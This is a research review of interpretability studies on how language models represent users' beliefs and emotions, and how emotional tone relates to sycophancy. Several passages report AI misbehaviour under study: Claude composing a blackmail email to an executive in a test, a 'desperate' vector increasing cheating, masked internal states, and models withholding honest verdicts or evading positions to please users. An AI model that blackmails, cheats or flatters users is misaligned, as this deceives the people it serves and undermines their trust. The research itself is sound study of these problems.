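Researchers who study beliefs in language models also have to work out whose beliefs they are. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) studied this in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* by giving stories to Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker secretly replaces it with almond milk. The statement "The pitcher contains oat milk" is now false, but Noor still believes it. The researchers trained probes to judge such statements from Noor's point of view and from that of an all-knowing observer, whose view they treat as the model's own.

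Many of the model's attention heads accurately reflected the observer's view. Most heads were no better than guessing on the character's view, but a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. If emotions work similarly, the tone of a scene could be readable almost anywhere in the model, while one person's feelings are readable in only a few places. A mood probe trained without separating the two would then probably detect the scene's tone rather than the person's feelings.

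Zhu and colleagues also steered the models along a direction for cases where the character believes a statement and the observer does not. Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while steering along a random direction left it at 33%. Its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, but the share of stories where it got both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%. Steering that model seems to have shifted its answers toward false beliefs more than it improved its tracking of who believes what.

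The observer's view is also what is true in the story, so the evidence doesn't establish that it is the model's own belief. Noor is a character in the story, not the user.

Kamdar (2025), in *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, studied the question in dialogue. GPT-5-mini played users who accepted, rejected or were unsure about 121 claims, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. After the user revealed a view, the conversation went off topic for three to six turns and then returned to the claim with a neutral question. At the end of that question, a probe on Qwen3-8B identified the user's view with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for a classifier based on word counts. A second probe identified with 78.3% accuracy whether the claim was true.

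Kamdar then blocked the last token from attending to the user's first message and retrained both probes. Accuracy on the user's view fell to 38–40%, where guessing among three options would give about 33%. Accuracy on the truth stayed above 80%, as expected if the model learned the facts in pretraining rather than from the user's message.

This is good evidence that the model looked up the user's view when the conversation came back to it. The messages in between could still attend to the first one, and the last token could still attend to those messages, so the probe should have found more of the user's view if the model had been copying it forward from turn to turn. Kamdar cautions that the block removes many pathways at once, so the result doesn't rule out a lasting record.

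Steering with the difference between belief and disbelief had no reliable effect on the answers. The directions for different claims had cosine similarities of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with each other, so there was no obvious general direction for "the user believes this". Directions for emotions, however, generalise across situations. The model must still link a general direction for fear to the person who is afraid.

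### When someone else takes over

If a model keeps facts about a user, it should discard them when a different person starts typing. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes a test of this in Llama-3.2-3B, using the user's age. Each conversation had five user messages, the first two from a person in one age group and the last three from a person in another. In 48 conversations the first user announced the change, and in 48 others the new user began typing unannounced.

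With an announcement, the age probe switched to the new group almost immediately. Without one, the switch took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age. So the age reading follows the recent text closely and does not behave like a fixed entry.

But the wording of the conversations contained strong clues. In one, a child asking about a teddy bear is replaced without warning by someone who needs a memo about project deadlines. A classifier that looked only at words would probably update just as fast. The announcements had a similar problem. One of them, "Hi, this is his mother", reveals the new user's approximate age as well as the change of user.

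A better test would follow a panicking user's messages with a bare announcement, such as "Someone else is typing now", and then a neutral question. If the model stored the panic as a fact about the first user, the announcement alone should lower the reading for the current user's panic. If the reading instead reflected the tone of the conversation, it should stay high until calmer text accumulated. The experiment measured only age, so we can't infer from it which would happen with mood.

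### Looked up when needed, or part of the text

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) used probes on Qwen3 and Llama models, with about 400,000 Reddit utterances, and found that emotional information persists for hundreds of tokens. This might seem to suggest that the models store the user's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues saw a similar effect when a user said that things in their marriage had been "really hard" or "really good", then described an anniversary party in identical words. During the party description, the early layers barely differed between the two versions, but the late layers still differed.

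But persistence fits the alternatives equally well. An emotional opening can affect everything after it without the model attributing the emotion to anyone, and a model that can attend to earlier tokens can recover an emotion long after the user expressed it. The probe that Sofroniew and colleagues trained on dialogues with characters hiding their emotions was also inconsistent. It was right 83% of the time when the character was discussing other people, but only 39% when the character kept to a neutral topic.

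The accounts make different predictions about experiments that nobody appears to have run on a user's mood:

| Experiment | Stored fact about the user | Looked up when needed | Tone of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation turns to neutral topics | The mood stays readable throughout | The mood is readable again when the text calls for it | The reading fades as neutral text accumulates |
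| The last token can't attend to the message that revealed the mood | Little changes | The reading collapses | The reading falls only as far as that message set the tone |
| Someone else starts typing | The reading resets | The model looks for the new user's mood | The reading stays the same until the tone changes |
| Only a friend's mood changes | Little changes | Little changes unless the text turns to the friend | The reading changes |

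The evidence that the model looks emotions up is stronger than the evidence that it tracks tone. The "her" result is hard to explain in any other way, and Kamdar's masking experiment found the same process for a user's beliefs. The remark about the mood probe suggests that the model tracks tone, but it has no published data behind it and may describe the probe more than the model. If the author trained the probe on conversations like Chen and colleagues', in which sad users have sad conversations, the training data would not have separated the user's mood from the tone. The probe could then mostly follow tone even if Llama binds emotions to the right people.

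Both accounts could also be true, with a general tone readable at most tokens and a particular person's emotion appearing when the text turns to that person. The idea that the model stores a record of the user's mood has the least support, and the evidence that it stores a record of the user's age or education is not much stronger.

Kamdar's experiment could be adapted to test this. A user would mention a panic attack, spend several turns on other subjects, including a cheerful friend, and then ask either how to cope that evening or how to convert inches to centimetres. If the model looks up the user's mood only when it is relevant, the panic should be readable after the question about coping, much less readable after the one about centimetres, and not readable at all once the last token can no longer attend to the message about the attack.

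## How the emotional tone of a reply is set

A model that recognizes a user's fear can still reply in a frightened, soothing or businesslike tone. Measurements taken between the user's last word and the reply show roughly where that tone is set.

### Eight messages and a colon

Sad messages usually get sombre replies, so a "sad" reading between the two could belong to either. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore put together eight messages that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be unlikely to answer in the user's own mood. Each ends with "What do you think?", and Claude wrote the first 20 tokens of a reply to each:

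| What the user says | Apparent mood | How the reply begins |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems like Claude make them nervous | Nervous | Calls this a reasonable reaction |
| Their boss fired them after fifteen years | Upset | Calls it a rough situation and starts a list |
| Claude's last response wasted their time | Annoyed | Thanks them for being direct |
| They put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency | Confident | Expresses concern |
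| They have had chest pains but aren't worried | Unworried | Insists that the pains need attention |
| They will drive all night after 24 hours awake | Unworried | Calls the decision risky |
| They have to write another boring report | Bored | Defends boring reports |
| Honey never spoils | Amazed | Shares the amazement |

The team read the emotion vectors at the full stop before the closing question, at the colon after "Assistant", and across the words of the reply. Readings at the full stop and the colon correlated at only 0.11. The "loving" reading rose at the colon for all eight messages. Excitement could carry over from the user to the assistant, but when the user criticised Claude or was afraid of AI, calm appeared only on the assistant's side.

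Readings at the colon correlated with readings during the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the full stop. The colon readings therefore account for about 76% of the variation in the reply readings, and the full-stop readings for about 35%. Much of the reply's tone can be read before its first word, and that tone doesn't simply copy the user's.

The correlation between the full stop and the colon could be low even if the model still represents the user's emotion. The vectors in this test came from stories and mostly follow whoever is speaking, so we would expect their readings to change when the speaker changes at the colon. The user's nervousness could still be present along the other-speaker vectors, which the team did not measure here.

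The evidence is also thin, because the team picked the messages by hand and only about half of them come from an unhappy user. In the messages about cryptocurrency, chest pain and driving, the danger alone could explain Claude's concern. No message is paired with one that gives the same facts but changes the user's mood. If each message counted as one data point, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.20 to 0.91 for the correlation of 0.59, and from 0.43 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.87. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because each message supplies readings for several emotions, but those readings aren't independent.

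The three correlations are also hard to reconcile. Let *a* be the correlation between the full stop and the reply (0.59), *b* the one between the colon and the reply (0.87), and *c* the one between the full stop and the colon (0.11). If all three came from the same readings, the full stop and the colon together would predict this share of the variation in the reply:

*R*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2*abc*) / (1 − *c*²)

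The result is 1.004, and a share can't exceed 1. Rounding could explain the excess, but the true value would still be about 0.99 or higher, and sampled text is unlikely to be that predictable. The figure of 0.11 probably comes from a different selection of readings. The comparison between 0.87 and 0.59 doesn't depend on that figure.

Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar pattern in the blackmail test. They wrote six versions of the prompt and ran each 50 times. Versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings at the colon, before Claude had written anything.

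Activations at the colon before the reply may predict the reply's tone without causing it, because every token of the reply can also attend directly to the user's message. A direct test would copy the colon's activations from a run with a furious user into a run with a neutral one, leaving both messages unchanged. If the reply to the neutral user became more apologetic, the colon would be helping to set the tone.

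### From the emotion of the words to the emotion of the reply

A colon has no emotional meaning of its own, so emotional information reaches it gradually, as each layer draws on earlier tokens.

Sofroniew and colleagues describe how the representation of emotion changes across a model's layers. The earliest layers represent the emotional associations of individual words, whatever the context. Early-middle layers, which they call "sensory", represent the emotion of the current phrase. Middle-late layers, which they call "action", represent the emotion relevant to the words that come next.

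A reply can't depend on the earliest layers alone, because they respond to the word "sad" in much the same way whether the user says they are feeling sad right now or says they are not. A reply based only on the word's associations would console both users. By the word "now", the earliest layers have begun to distinguish the two statements, but at the colon after "Assistant", the difference appears only in the later layers.

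In the anniversary party example, the late layers carry a difference between the two cases through the identical description. This difference becomes very pronounced at the colon, where the "happy" reading is much higher for the couple whose marriage is going well. Claude is probably preparing to celebrate with one user and to respond carefully to the other.

The reading at the colon moves toward the user's mood here, as it would in contagion. But the shift could also reflect the user's situation, since a struggling marriage calls for different advice even if the user feels cheerful about it. To separate these explanations, every version of the message would have to describe a marriage in trouble, with only the user's feelings about it changing.

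The progression also affects how to interpret a probe. Most of the Claude results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, where the vectors tend to represent the emotion of upcoming text. A "sad" reading taken at the colon in that layer is better evidence of the reply's emotion than of the user's. An early-layer reading taken on the user's words may reflect only their vocabulary.

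### A cheerful user and a dangerous dose

The Tylenol message comes from a user who feels great and wants more of the drug. Its two versions differ only in the first digit of the dose, 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, so the seriousness of the situation changes while the user's stated emotion stays the same.

The model processes text from left to right, so its activations are identical in both versions on "I feel really great right now" and can differ only from the dose onward. At the digit, the early layers show no clear difference in emotion. In the later layers, the gap in the "terrified" reading is already present on the user's cheerful words about the pain, and it widens sharply at the colon.

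The reading appears to reflect the danger of the dose. It is neither recognition nor contagion, because the user has no terror to recognise or pass on. In a plainer version, where the user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" reading before the reply rises steadily and the "calm" reading falls as the dose becomes dangerous.

The reading could also represent a future emotion of the user's, if the model expects the user to become frightened on learning the truth. If Peiris's view is right, the reading represents the overdose itself rather than an emotion, and the emotion vectors miss any part of the situation that doesn't resemble an emotion.

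The experiment also needs a user who is terrified after taking a safe dose. If the "terrified" reading rose on that user's words and fell at the colon just before the reply, the model would be representing the user's fear while preparing a calm reply. If the reading stayed high at the colon and the reply sounded alarmed, the user's fear would have spread to the model, which would have no other reason for alarm about a safe dose.

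Danger produces similar activations in other conversations. When a user asks whether it is safe to mix cocaine and alcohol, the "afraid" vector is active on Claude's warnings about heart attack and stroke, though the question expresses no fear. When a hypothetical user describes a plan for suicide, the "desperate" vector is highly active on the message and throughout the reply, especially where Claude urges them to contact a crisis line. The reply is urgent because someone's life is at risk, although its match with the user's emotion resembles contagion. The "loving" vector is also active, on sentences that express care.

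### How often replies copy the user's emotion

Readings from one Claude model can't show how often assistants copy users' emotions in practice. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), Zhang and Zhong measured this in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models replied to emotional messages written like Reddit posts, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the emotion in each reply. Zhang and Zhong also tried two system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), one describing the model as very emotional and the other as always calm and composed.

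The table gives the percentage of messages with each emotion that received a reply with the same emotion:

| User's emotion | Qwen, no prompt | Qwen, emotional | Qwen, calm | Llama, no prompt | Llama, emotional | Llama, calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 18 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 20 | 14 |
| Disgust | 14 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Fear | 40 | 48 | 32 | 37 | 50 | 42 |
| Sadness | 56 | 95 | 51 | 49 | 82 | 51 |
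| Joy | 81 | 76 | 73 | 58 | 56 | 60 |

Without a system prompt, the models rarely answered anger with anger or disgust with disgust. However, about 60% of the angry replies went to angry users, who wrote only around 16% of the messages in the full dataset, so an angry message made an angry reply considerably more likely.

The emotional system prompt made the models reply sadly to almost everyone, rather than copy every emotion more. Only 15% of the sad replies went to sad users, down from about 50% without the prompt. Most of the increase in sad replies to sad users therefore reflects a change in the models' usual tone. A transfer matrix would remove that part because it subtracts the replies to neutral users. The calm prompt changed Llama's replies little but cut Qwen's angry replies to angry users by about two thirds, though Zhang and Zhong describe it as having little effect.

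The labels are a weakness. Qwen models labelled the messages and the replies, and also wrote some of the messages. One message the paper gives as an example of sadness reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" The model replied by thanking the user warmly, which would count as a failure to copy sadness.

High rates of matching sadness are also hard to interpret, since a sombre tone can be what the user needs. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes a benchmark that rewards such a tone. In one test case, a user is disappointed because their boyfriend cancelled a day at an amusement park. Models score well for a subdued reply that reflects the disappointment and badly for telling the user to stay positive. A model could earn a high score through empathy, contagion or practice on the benchmark.

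In another experiment, Zhang and Zhong trained a probe to identify the user's original emotion from the model's activations at different points in the reply, up to 400 tokens in. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded much faster. But the models copied joy most often and seldom copied anger. If a lasting signal meant that the model had caught the emotion, we would expect joy to remain detectable longer than anger.

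The trace may still not represent the user's anger. A reply to an angry user probably contains apologies and explanations, and a probe could learn to infer the anger from those. Zhang and Zhong had no classifier that used only the words of the reply, so they could not rule this out.

The drop that Bollepally and colleagues found between users' messages and Llama-3.2-3B's replies also appears without labelling each reply with a single emotion. Average cosine similarity to the direction for the user's emotion fell from 0.239 in the messages to 0.125 in the replies. It fell by 0.269 for furious users and 0.166 for devastated ones, but rose by 0.070 for grateful ones. The model processed each reply without the surrounding conversation, so these figures describe the tone of the text, not the model's state while writing it. They support the finding that these small assistants' replies reflect users'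 pleasant emotions more readily than their anger.

### Answers to negative questions

Bardol (2025) makes the stronger claim that GPT-4 counterbalances negativity. Negatively worded questions got positive answers 34.6% of the time, compared with 15.4% for neutrally worded ones. Bardol calls this "emotional rebound" and describes it as a kind of comfort mode.

The wording of the questions suggests that the rebound may instead consist largely of GPT-4 disagreeing with doubtful users. In the negative version of the question about whether coffee improves concentration, the user calls the idea dubious and asks GPT-4 to agree. That user is sceptical, not upset. Because GPT-4's ratings measured agreement rather than emotional tone, an answer that politely defended coffee could count as positive.

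The abstract's percentages for negative prompts conflict with the table and instead match the totals for all 156 prompts. Bardol also reports that the effect of tone disappears on sensitive topics such as justice and drugs, but the table for those topics shows large differences, with the share of neutral answers ranging from 33% to 92%. The study is better evidence that wording affects GPT-4's answers than that GPT-4 comforts distressed people.

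### Newer assistants and companion chatbots

The best behavioural evidence for more recent models comes from *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026). Between January and May 2026, they tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model responded to opinions from Reddit as if the user had written them. In some runs, the system prompt added that the user had recently been feeling sad, lonely, distressed, angry, happy, content or optimistic.

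Li and colleagues tested seven models with seven moods and compared each of the 49 combinations with runs that mentioned no mood. In all 49, mentioning a mood led to replies with stronger emotional reactions, according to a classifier trained to detect empathy. In 46, it also made the mix of emotions in the reply differ significantly more from that in the user's post. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' support can be generic and detached from what the user expressed.

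This result is weaker evidence against contagion than it looks, because the experiment compared the replies with the emotion in the post, which stayed the same when the stated mood changed. Suppose an irritable post about parking comes from a user whom the system prompt describes as sad. If the reply became sadder, it would move away from the irritation in the post, and the experiment would record greater divergence. The result could therefore include contagion from the stated mood. Comparing the existing replies with that mood would settle whether it does.

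Companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or partners, can copy a user's anger. *Illusions of Intimacy* found that these chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than their users overall, and more joy and optimism. But when a user's message was the first in the conversation to express strong anger, the chatbot's next reply was angrier than usual. In one exchange, a user swore at a chatbot, which replied that it was screaming in rage.

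The conversations came from screenshots that people posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, and people tend to share the most dramatic ones. Many of the chatbots were playing characters. A character may shout back because the role requires it, so the reply would count as contagion only if the same character was calmer with a calm user.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found a milder pattern in Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, when simulated users talked to it as a boyfriend or girlfriend. Replika expressed curiosity most often and seldom expressed disapproval or disappointment, even when a user might have needed to hear it. But about 60% of what the simulated users expressed was neutrality, approval, desire or confusion, so Replika had fewer chances to copy anger than the chatbots in the Reddit screenshots.

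### Emotions that are implied but not expressed

Sofroniew and colleagues found a set of vectors that makes it harder to conclude from a model's calm reply to an angry user that the anger had no effect beyond recognition. They were looking for emotions that a speaker has but does not show, so they generated dialogues in which the felt and expressed emotions differ. In one, Cameron has missed a promotion and privately feels desperate about medical bills, but calmly tells a colleague that the successful candidate will do well.

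The team paired each of 15 hidden emotions with each of the other 14 as the displayed emotion and generated 100 dialogues per pair, or 21,000 in all. To get the vector for hidden anger, for example, it averaged the activations on the speaker's words across every dialogue with hidden anger, then subtracted the average for all 15 emotions. Because each hidden emotion appears with many displayed ones, the effect of any particular displayed emotion should largely cancel out.

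The team found that these vectors activate on ordinary text in which someone plays an emotion down. The anger vector activates when people say that they aren't angry, or that it's okay, when they have reason to be angry. The researchers therefore call these "emotion deflection" vectors. The vectors for pleasant emotions were harder to interpret, perhaps because people have fewer reasons to hide happiness.

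The deflection vectors have little in common with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions. The anger-deflection vector is closer to "docile" and "hurt" than to "angry". The deflection vectors kept about 80% of their length after the team removed almost everything they shared with the ordinary emotion vectors, and the remainder still favoured words related to the hidden emotion. But a random vector would have kept nearly all of its length, so the two sets overlap somewhat.

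These vectors can reveal a change that is not visible in the tone of a reply. The team sent Claude nine hostile messages, such as one calling it useless and another threatening to have it shut down. Claude replied calmly, and during its replies the anger-deflection vector was active while the ordinary anger vector was not. Eight messages about injustice, such as a scam that cost a grandmother her savings, did not activate the deflection vector. Claude expressed its disapproval openly in those replies, so it had nothing to deflect. Calm and neutral messages did not activate the vector either, once the team had removed the overlap with ordinary emotions. Strongly positive messages did, and the researchers cannot explain why.

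It isn't clear whose anger Claude is deflecting. The user may be angry, but an insult would also anger many people in Claude's position. Some of the hostile messages contain no obvious anger. One cheerfully mocks Claude, and another states that a better model will replace it. If the vector were equally active for those messages, Claude would probably be representing how someone might react to the insult, whereas activity mainly for furious users could be a trace of their anger. The team reports only the pattern for the hostile messages as a group.

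Steering experiments suggest that these vectors represent a way of speaking more than an underlying feeling. The team gave the model a short scene about David, whose grandmother has just died, and had it write his reply to a friend's offer of help. Without steering, David says he feels lost. With the sadness-deflection vector added, he denies his sadness, saying he is fine and needs to be alone. With the ordinary sadness vector subtracted instead, he expresses no sadness and cheerfully says he is excited.

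The blackmail test supports the same interpretation. While Claude wrote its polite, threatening email, the anger-deflection vector was active and the ordinary anger vector was much less active. Adding deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often Claude blackmailed the executive. If the vectors represented suppressed rage, adding them would probably have made blackmail more common.

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression might leave the underlying representations intact and teach the model to mask them. The deflection vectors are weak evidence of this because they seem to represent the masking without a feeling behind it. The ordinary "desperate" vector is better evidence because it increased cheating even when Claude's reasoning seemed composed.

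## Sycophancy as a response to a recognised emotion or as a shift in the model's own

Sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy or honest judgement to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a user who has been lonely for months says they walked out of a friend's wedding after a petty argument, and the model replies that they did what they needed to do. The model may have recognised the loneliness and withheld its judgement that walking out was unkind. Or its own reply may have become so warm that approval followed naturally.

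The reply alone can't show which of these happened. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) makes the related point that the same validating phrases can comfort a person or reinforce a mistaken belief.

### Two routes to the same answer

In what we can call the recognition route, the model withholds criticism because it represents the user as vulnerable. In the tone route, the assistant's own writing becomes warmer or more excited, and its judgement then becomes less critical because such writing seldom contains much criticism.

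The tone route includes contagion, as when an excited user makes the assistant excited about a bad business plan. It also includes cases where an emotion the user doesn't feel distorts the assistant's judgement, as when a sad user makes it affectionate.

| | Recognition route | Tone route |
|---|---|---|
| A sad user asks about a stranger's behaviour | The model still criticises the stranger | The model goes easy on the stranger too |
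| A researcher makes the assistant warmer with an unemotional user | Little change | More sycophancy |
| A researcher holds the assistant's tone at its usual level with a sad user | The model still withholds criticism | The criticism returns |
| Remedy | Change what the model infers a vulnerable user needs | Train the model to keep its judgement when its tone is warm, or reduce the warmth |

If the recognition route is responsible, a colder model would be the wrong remedy, because the model would still withhold criticism and would also give less comfort. The two routes can also combine, since recognising sadness may make the assistant warmer, which may then soften its judgement.

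### Judging a narrator and judging the user

Li and colleagues found that seven models gave more emotional replies when told the user's mood, but they designed their experiment mainly to detect withheld judgements. They used 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and 400 from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion, where people share views they expect others to reject. They first asked each model, in five wordings, to comment on a post attributed to an unnamed narrator or anonymous user, and took the majority verdict. They then sent the same post as the user's own message and had GPT-4.1 label the stance of the reply. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

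In one post, the narrator is a juror who recognises the defendant as a bully from college, says nothing, and pushes the other jurors toward a conviction. A model judging the narrator called this highly unethical. When the user was the juror, it said more mildly that jurors should be impartial. When the system prompt added that the user had been feeling sad, it said that some satisfaction at the outcome was understandable.

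On the conflict posts, the models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama-3.3-70B) of the critical verdicts they had given about the narrator. They rarely shifted toward a harsher verdict. The rate was 4.0% for Llama and zero for Claude, though Claude had excused the narrator in only 6% of posts, so few of its verdicts could become harsher. On the opinion posts, Llama moved from disagreement to partial agreement in 46.8% of cases and from partial to full agreement in 39.5%. The models almost never went from disagreement to full agreement.

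Part of this gap may not be due to sycophancy. Li and colleagues asked for an evaluation of the narrator but sent the user's post without asking for one, so a model could reasonably have offered the user sympathy instead of a verdict. The comparisons between moods avoid this problem because the user's message is the same in each.

Mentioning a mood made the models withhold critical verdicts on the conflict posts more often. The average increase was 12.9 percentage points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed most, by 17.1 to 25.0 points depending on the mood, and Llama and Claude changed least. The experiment had no control in which the system prompt mentioned an unemotional fact, such as a recent house move. If any personal detail makes a model gentler, the effect specific to loneliness could be closer to the five-point gap between loneliness and joy.

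In the opinion posts, a user's negative mood generally made the models less likely to move from partial to full agreement, and they stopped taking a position instead. Among opinions that GPT-4o had disagreed with, the share of replies with no stance rose by 63.2 points when the user was angry and by 57.9 when the user was distressed. Li and colleagues call this "evasive sycophancy". The models discussed only the least contested part of a post, restated the opinion in vaguer terms, turned to the user's feelings, or asked a question.

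Sad users did not receive more agreement, and emotional reactions were strongest in replies that took no stance and weakest in replies that agreed. Both results count against the idea that warmth was swaying the models' judgement, and suggest that the models were avoiding a disagreement they could still have expressed. Positive moods, however, increased full agreement as well as neutrality. An optimistic user may receive an optimistic reply that approves of too much, as contagion would predict.

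Li and colleagues also tried having the user disclose the mood in an earlier message. Claude then withheld many more critical verdicts, with an increase of 16.0 points for distress. The user's own words may be a stronger sign of vulnerability than a note in the system prompt. But Claude also replied to the disclosure, and a sympathetic reply could have set a tone that it then continued. Replacing that reply with a plain acknowledgement would show how much the reply contributed.

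### What the model assumes the user wants

A doctor can see that a patient is frightened and still give the diagnosis. For recognition of distress to lead to sycophancy, the model must also infer that a vulnerable user wants reassurance more than information.

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied this step by asking models to describe the user's likely state of mind. On posts from r/AmItheAsshole, "seeking validation" appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's outputs and 27% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's. They also had models score nine assumptions from 0 to 1, such as that the user is right, or wants emotional support or information.

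A model's stated assumptions might not match anything it uses when it replies. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained probes on two Llama models' activations to predict the scores. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes for emotional support explained 91% of the variation in the scores, on average. They then steered with the probe directions:

- Strengthening assumptions such as the desire for emotional support or validation made replies more validating and less direct.
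- Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made replies less validating and slightly less likely to accept a flawed premise.
- Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made replies less direct, which the team had not expected.
- None of the assumptions had much effect on whether the models corrected factual errors.

Steering directly with probes for sycophancy also worked, but it cut a separate model's rating of reply quality by more than half. Steering with assumptions about the user cut it by about 10% at worst. Cheng and colleagues infer that these assumptions help cause sycophancy.

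This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the sycophancy scale counts emotional validation, so comforting a bereaved user would raise the score even if every sentence were true. Accepting a flawed premise is a clearer failure of judgement, and it changed only a little. A direction for "the user wants emotional support" could also partly represent a comforting reply, in which case steering with it might work by changing the reply's tone. The same doubt applies to the other-speaker vector for fear.

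Cheng and colleagues suggest that models assume people want reassurance because they learn mostly from conversations between people. The researchers asked crowdworkers what kind of support they would expect in response to statements that implicitly sought validation. Reassurance or empathy made up 94% of answers when the statements were addressed to another person, compared with 58% when they were addressed to an AI. Models may therefore treat a request for advice as a request for comfort more often than their users intend.

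### Making Claude warmer

Steering experiments provide the best evidence that tone can change judgement. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 scenarios in which users made implausible claims, and scored its replies for sycophancy and needless harshness. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding the "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" vector also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

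In one scenario, a user says they painted a flood six months before it happened and painted a person they had not yet met. The user believes their paintings predict the future and is now scared to paint disasters.

| Steering | Claude's reply |
|---|---|
| None | Explains coincidence and selective memory, suggests sealing a dated painting with a witness, and acknowledges the fear |
| "Loving" added | Suggests the user may have extraordinary intuition, calls it a gift, and recommends painting hopeful scenes |
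| "Loving" subtracted | Raises much the same objections as the unsteered reply, more bluntly |
| "Calm" subtracted | Swears, declares that the user is having a breakdown, and demands that they see a psychiatrist at once |

The user in this scenario is afraid, not loving. The steering results suggest that Claude would have become harsher if it had caught the user's fear, so the sycophantic reply isn't plain contagion. It resembles an excessive empathic response, in which affection for a frightened person becomes support for the belief that frightens them. The "happy" vector is a better candidate for contagion, because users who share a grand plan are often happy about it.

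The "loving" reading also rises without steering. One user believed that their late grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. The reading was high while Claude said the user was finding comfort in a meaningful pattern, and lower while it explained that brains are good at finding patterns. But affectionate sentences should activate an affection vector whatever caused Claude to write them. The steering results also don't show that a vulnerable user pushes Claude toward warmth nearly as strongly as steering does.

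*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) tested steering in other models, using multiple-choice questions about opinions. Lowering arousal cut sycophancy on political questions from 78% to 61%, and raising arousal increased it to 84%. In Claude, however, adding "calm", a low-arousal emotion, increased sycophancy. The results may differ because the tests do. A calm assistant may be less likely to pick the user's preferred answer from a list but more likely to leave a strange claim unchallenged in conversation.

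Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steered an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, with directions for warmth and for sycophancy:

| Steering | Sycophancy score | Warmth score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Warmth added | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Sycophancy subtracted | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Sycophancy subtracted and warmth added | 51.5 | 30.0 |
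| The same, after separating the two directions | 51.5 | 42.0 |

Adding warmth alone didn't increase sycophancy, but the sycophancy score was already high. Once the researchers had reduced sycophancy, adding warmth raised it by 5.5 points, a small effect in the direction the tone route predicts. Subtracting sycophancy reduced warmth by much more than adding warmth increased sycophancy. Making the two directions independent recovered some of the lost warmth without increasing sycophancy, so the same reduction in sycophancy doesn't require losing as much warmth.

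Sycophancy may also involve more than one mechanism. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared directions for agreeing with users' factual errors and for agreeing with their opinions. In a Gemma model, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each controlled both kinds of agreement about equally well. In a Llama model, the similarity was −0.11, and each direction controlled its own kind of agreement much better than the other. Tone could therefore have a large effect on one kind of sycophancy, or in one model, and very little effect elsewhere.

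### Training a model to be warm

Developers usually make a model warmer by training rather than steering it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

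The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by an average of 7.43 percentage points on questions with no personal context. When the user also stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. Adding a statement of sadness to a question widened the gap to 11.9 points, while adding admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.24. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

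Most of the 11.9-point gap was present when users expressed no sadness, so training for warmth harmed accuracy even without a vulnerable user to recognise. The remaining 4.5 points depended on the user's sadness. If a shared mood were responsible for those points, happy users should have had a similar effect on these cheerful, friendly models, but they did not. The training seems to have made the models more willing to protect a sad user's feelings.

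Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations but with cold, concise replies. These models performed about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth rather than training in general caused the errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three smaller models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with either warm replies or the original ones. Training on the original replies often lowered scores as much as training on the warm ones, or more. Llama-3.1-8B lost nine points on a test of common misconceptions with either version. On mathematics, it lost 14 points with the original replies but gained two with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long, general conversations and short factual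 tests.

The two controls are hard to compare because Ibrahim and colleagues tried cold replies on larger models with a tenth as many conversations, and rewriting replies to be concise may itself have helped with factual questions. Still, Shi and colleagues show that a drop in accuracy after warm training isn't enough to conclude that warmth caused it. But a general loss of ability can't easily explain why sadness widened the gap, because it should affect sad and neutral users alike.

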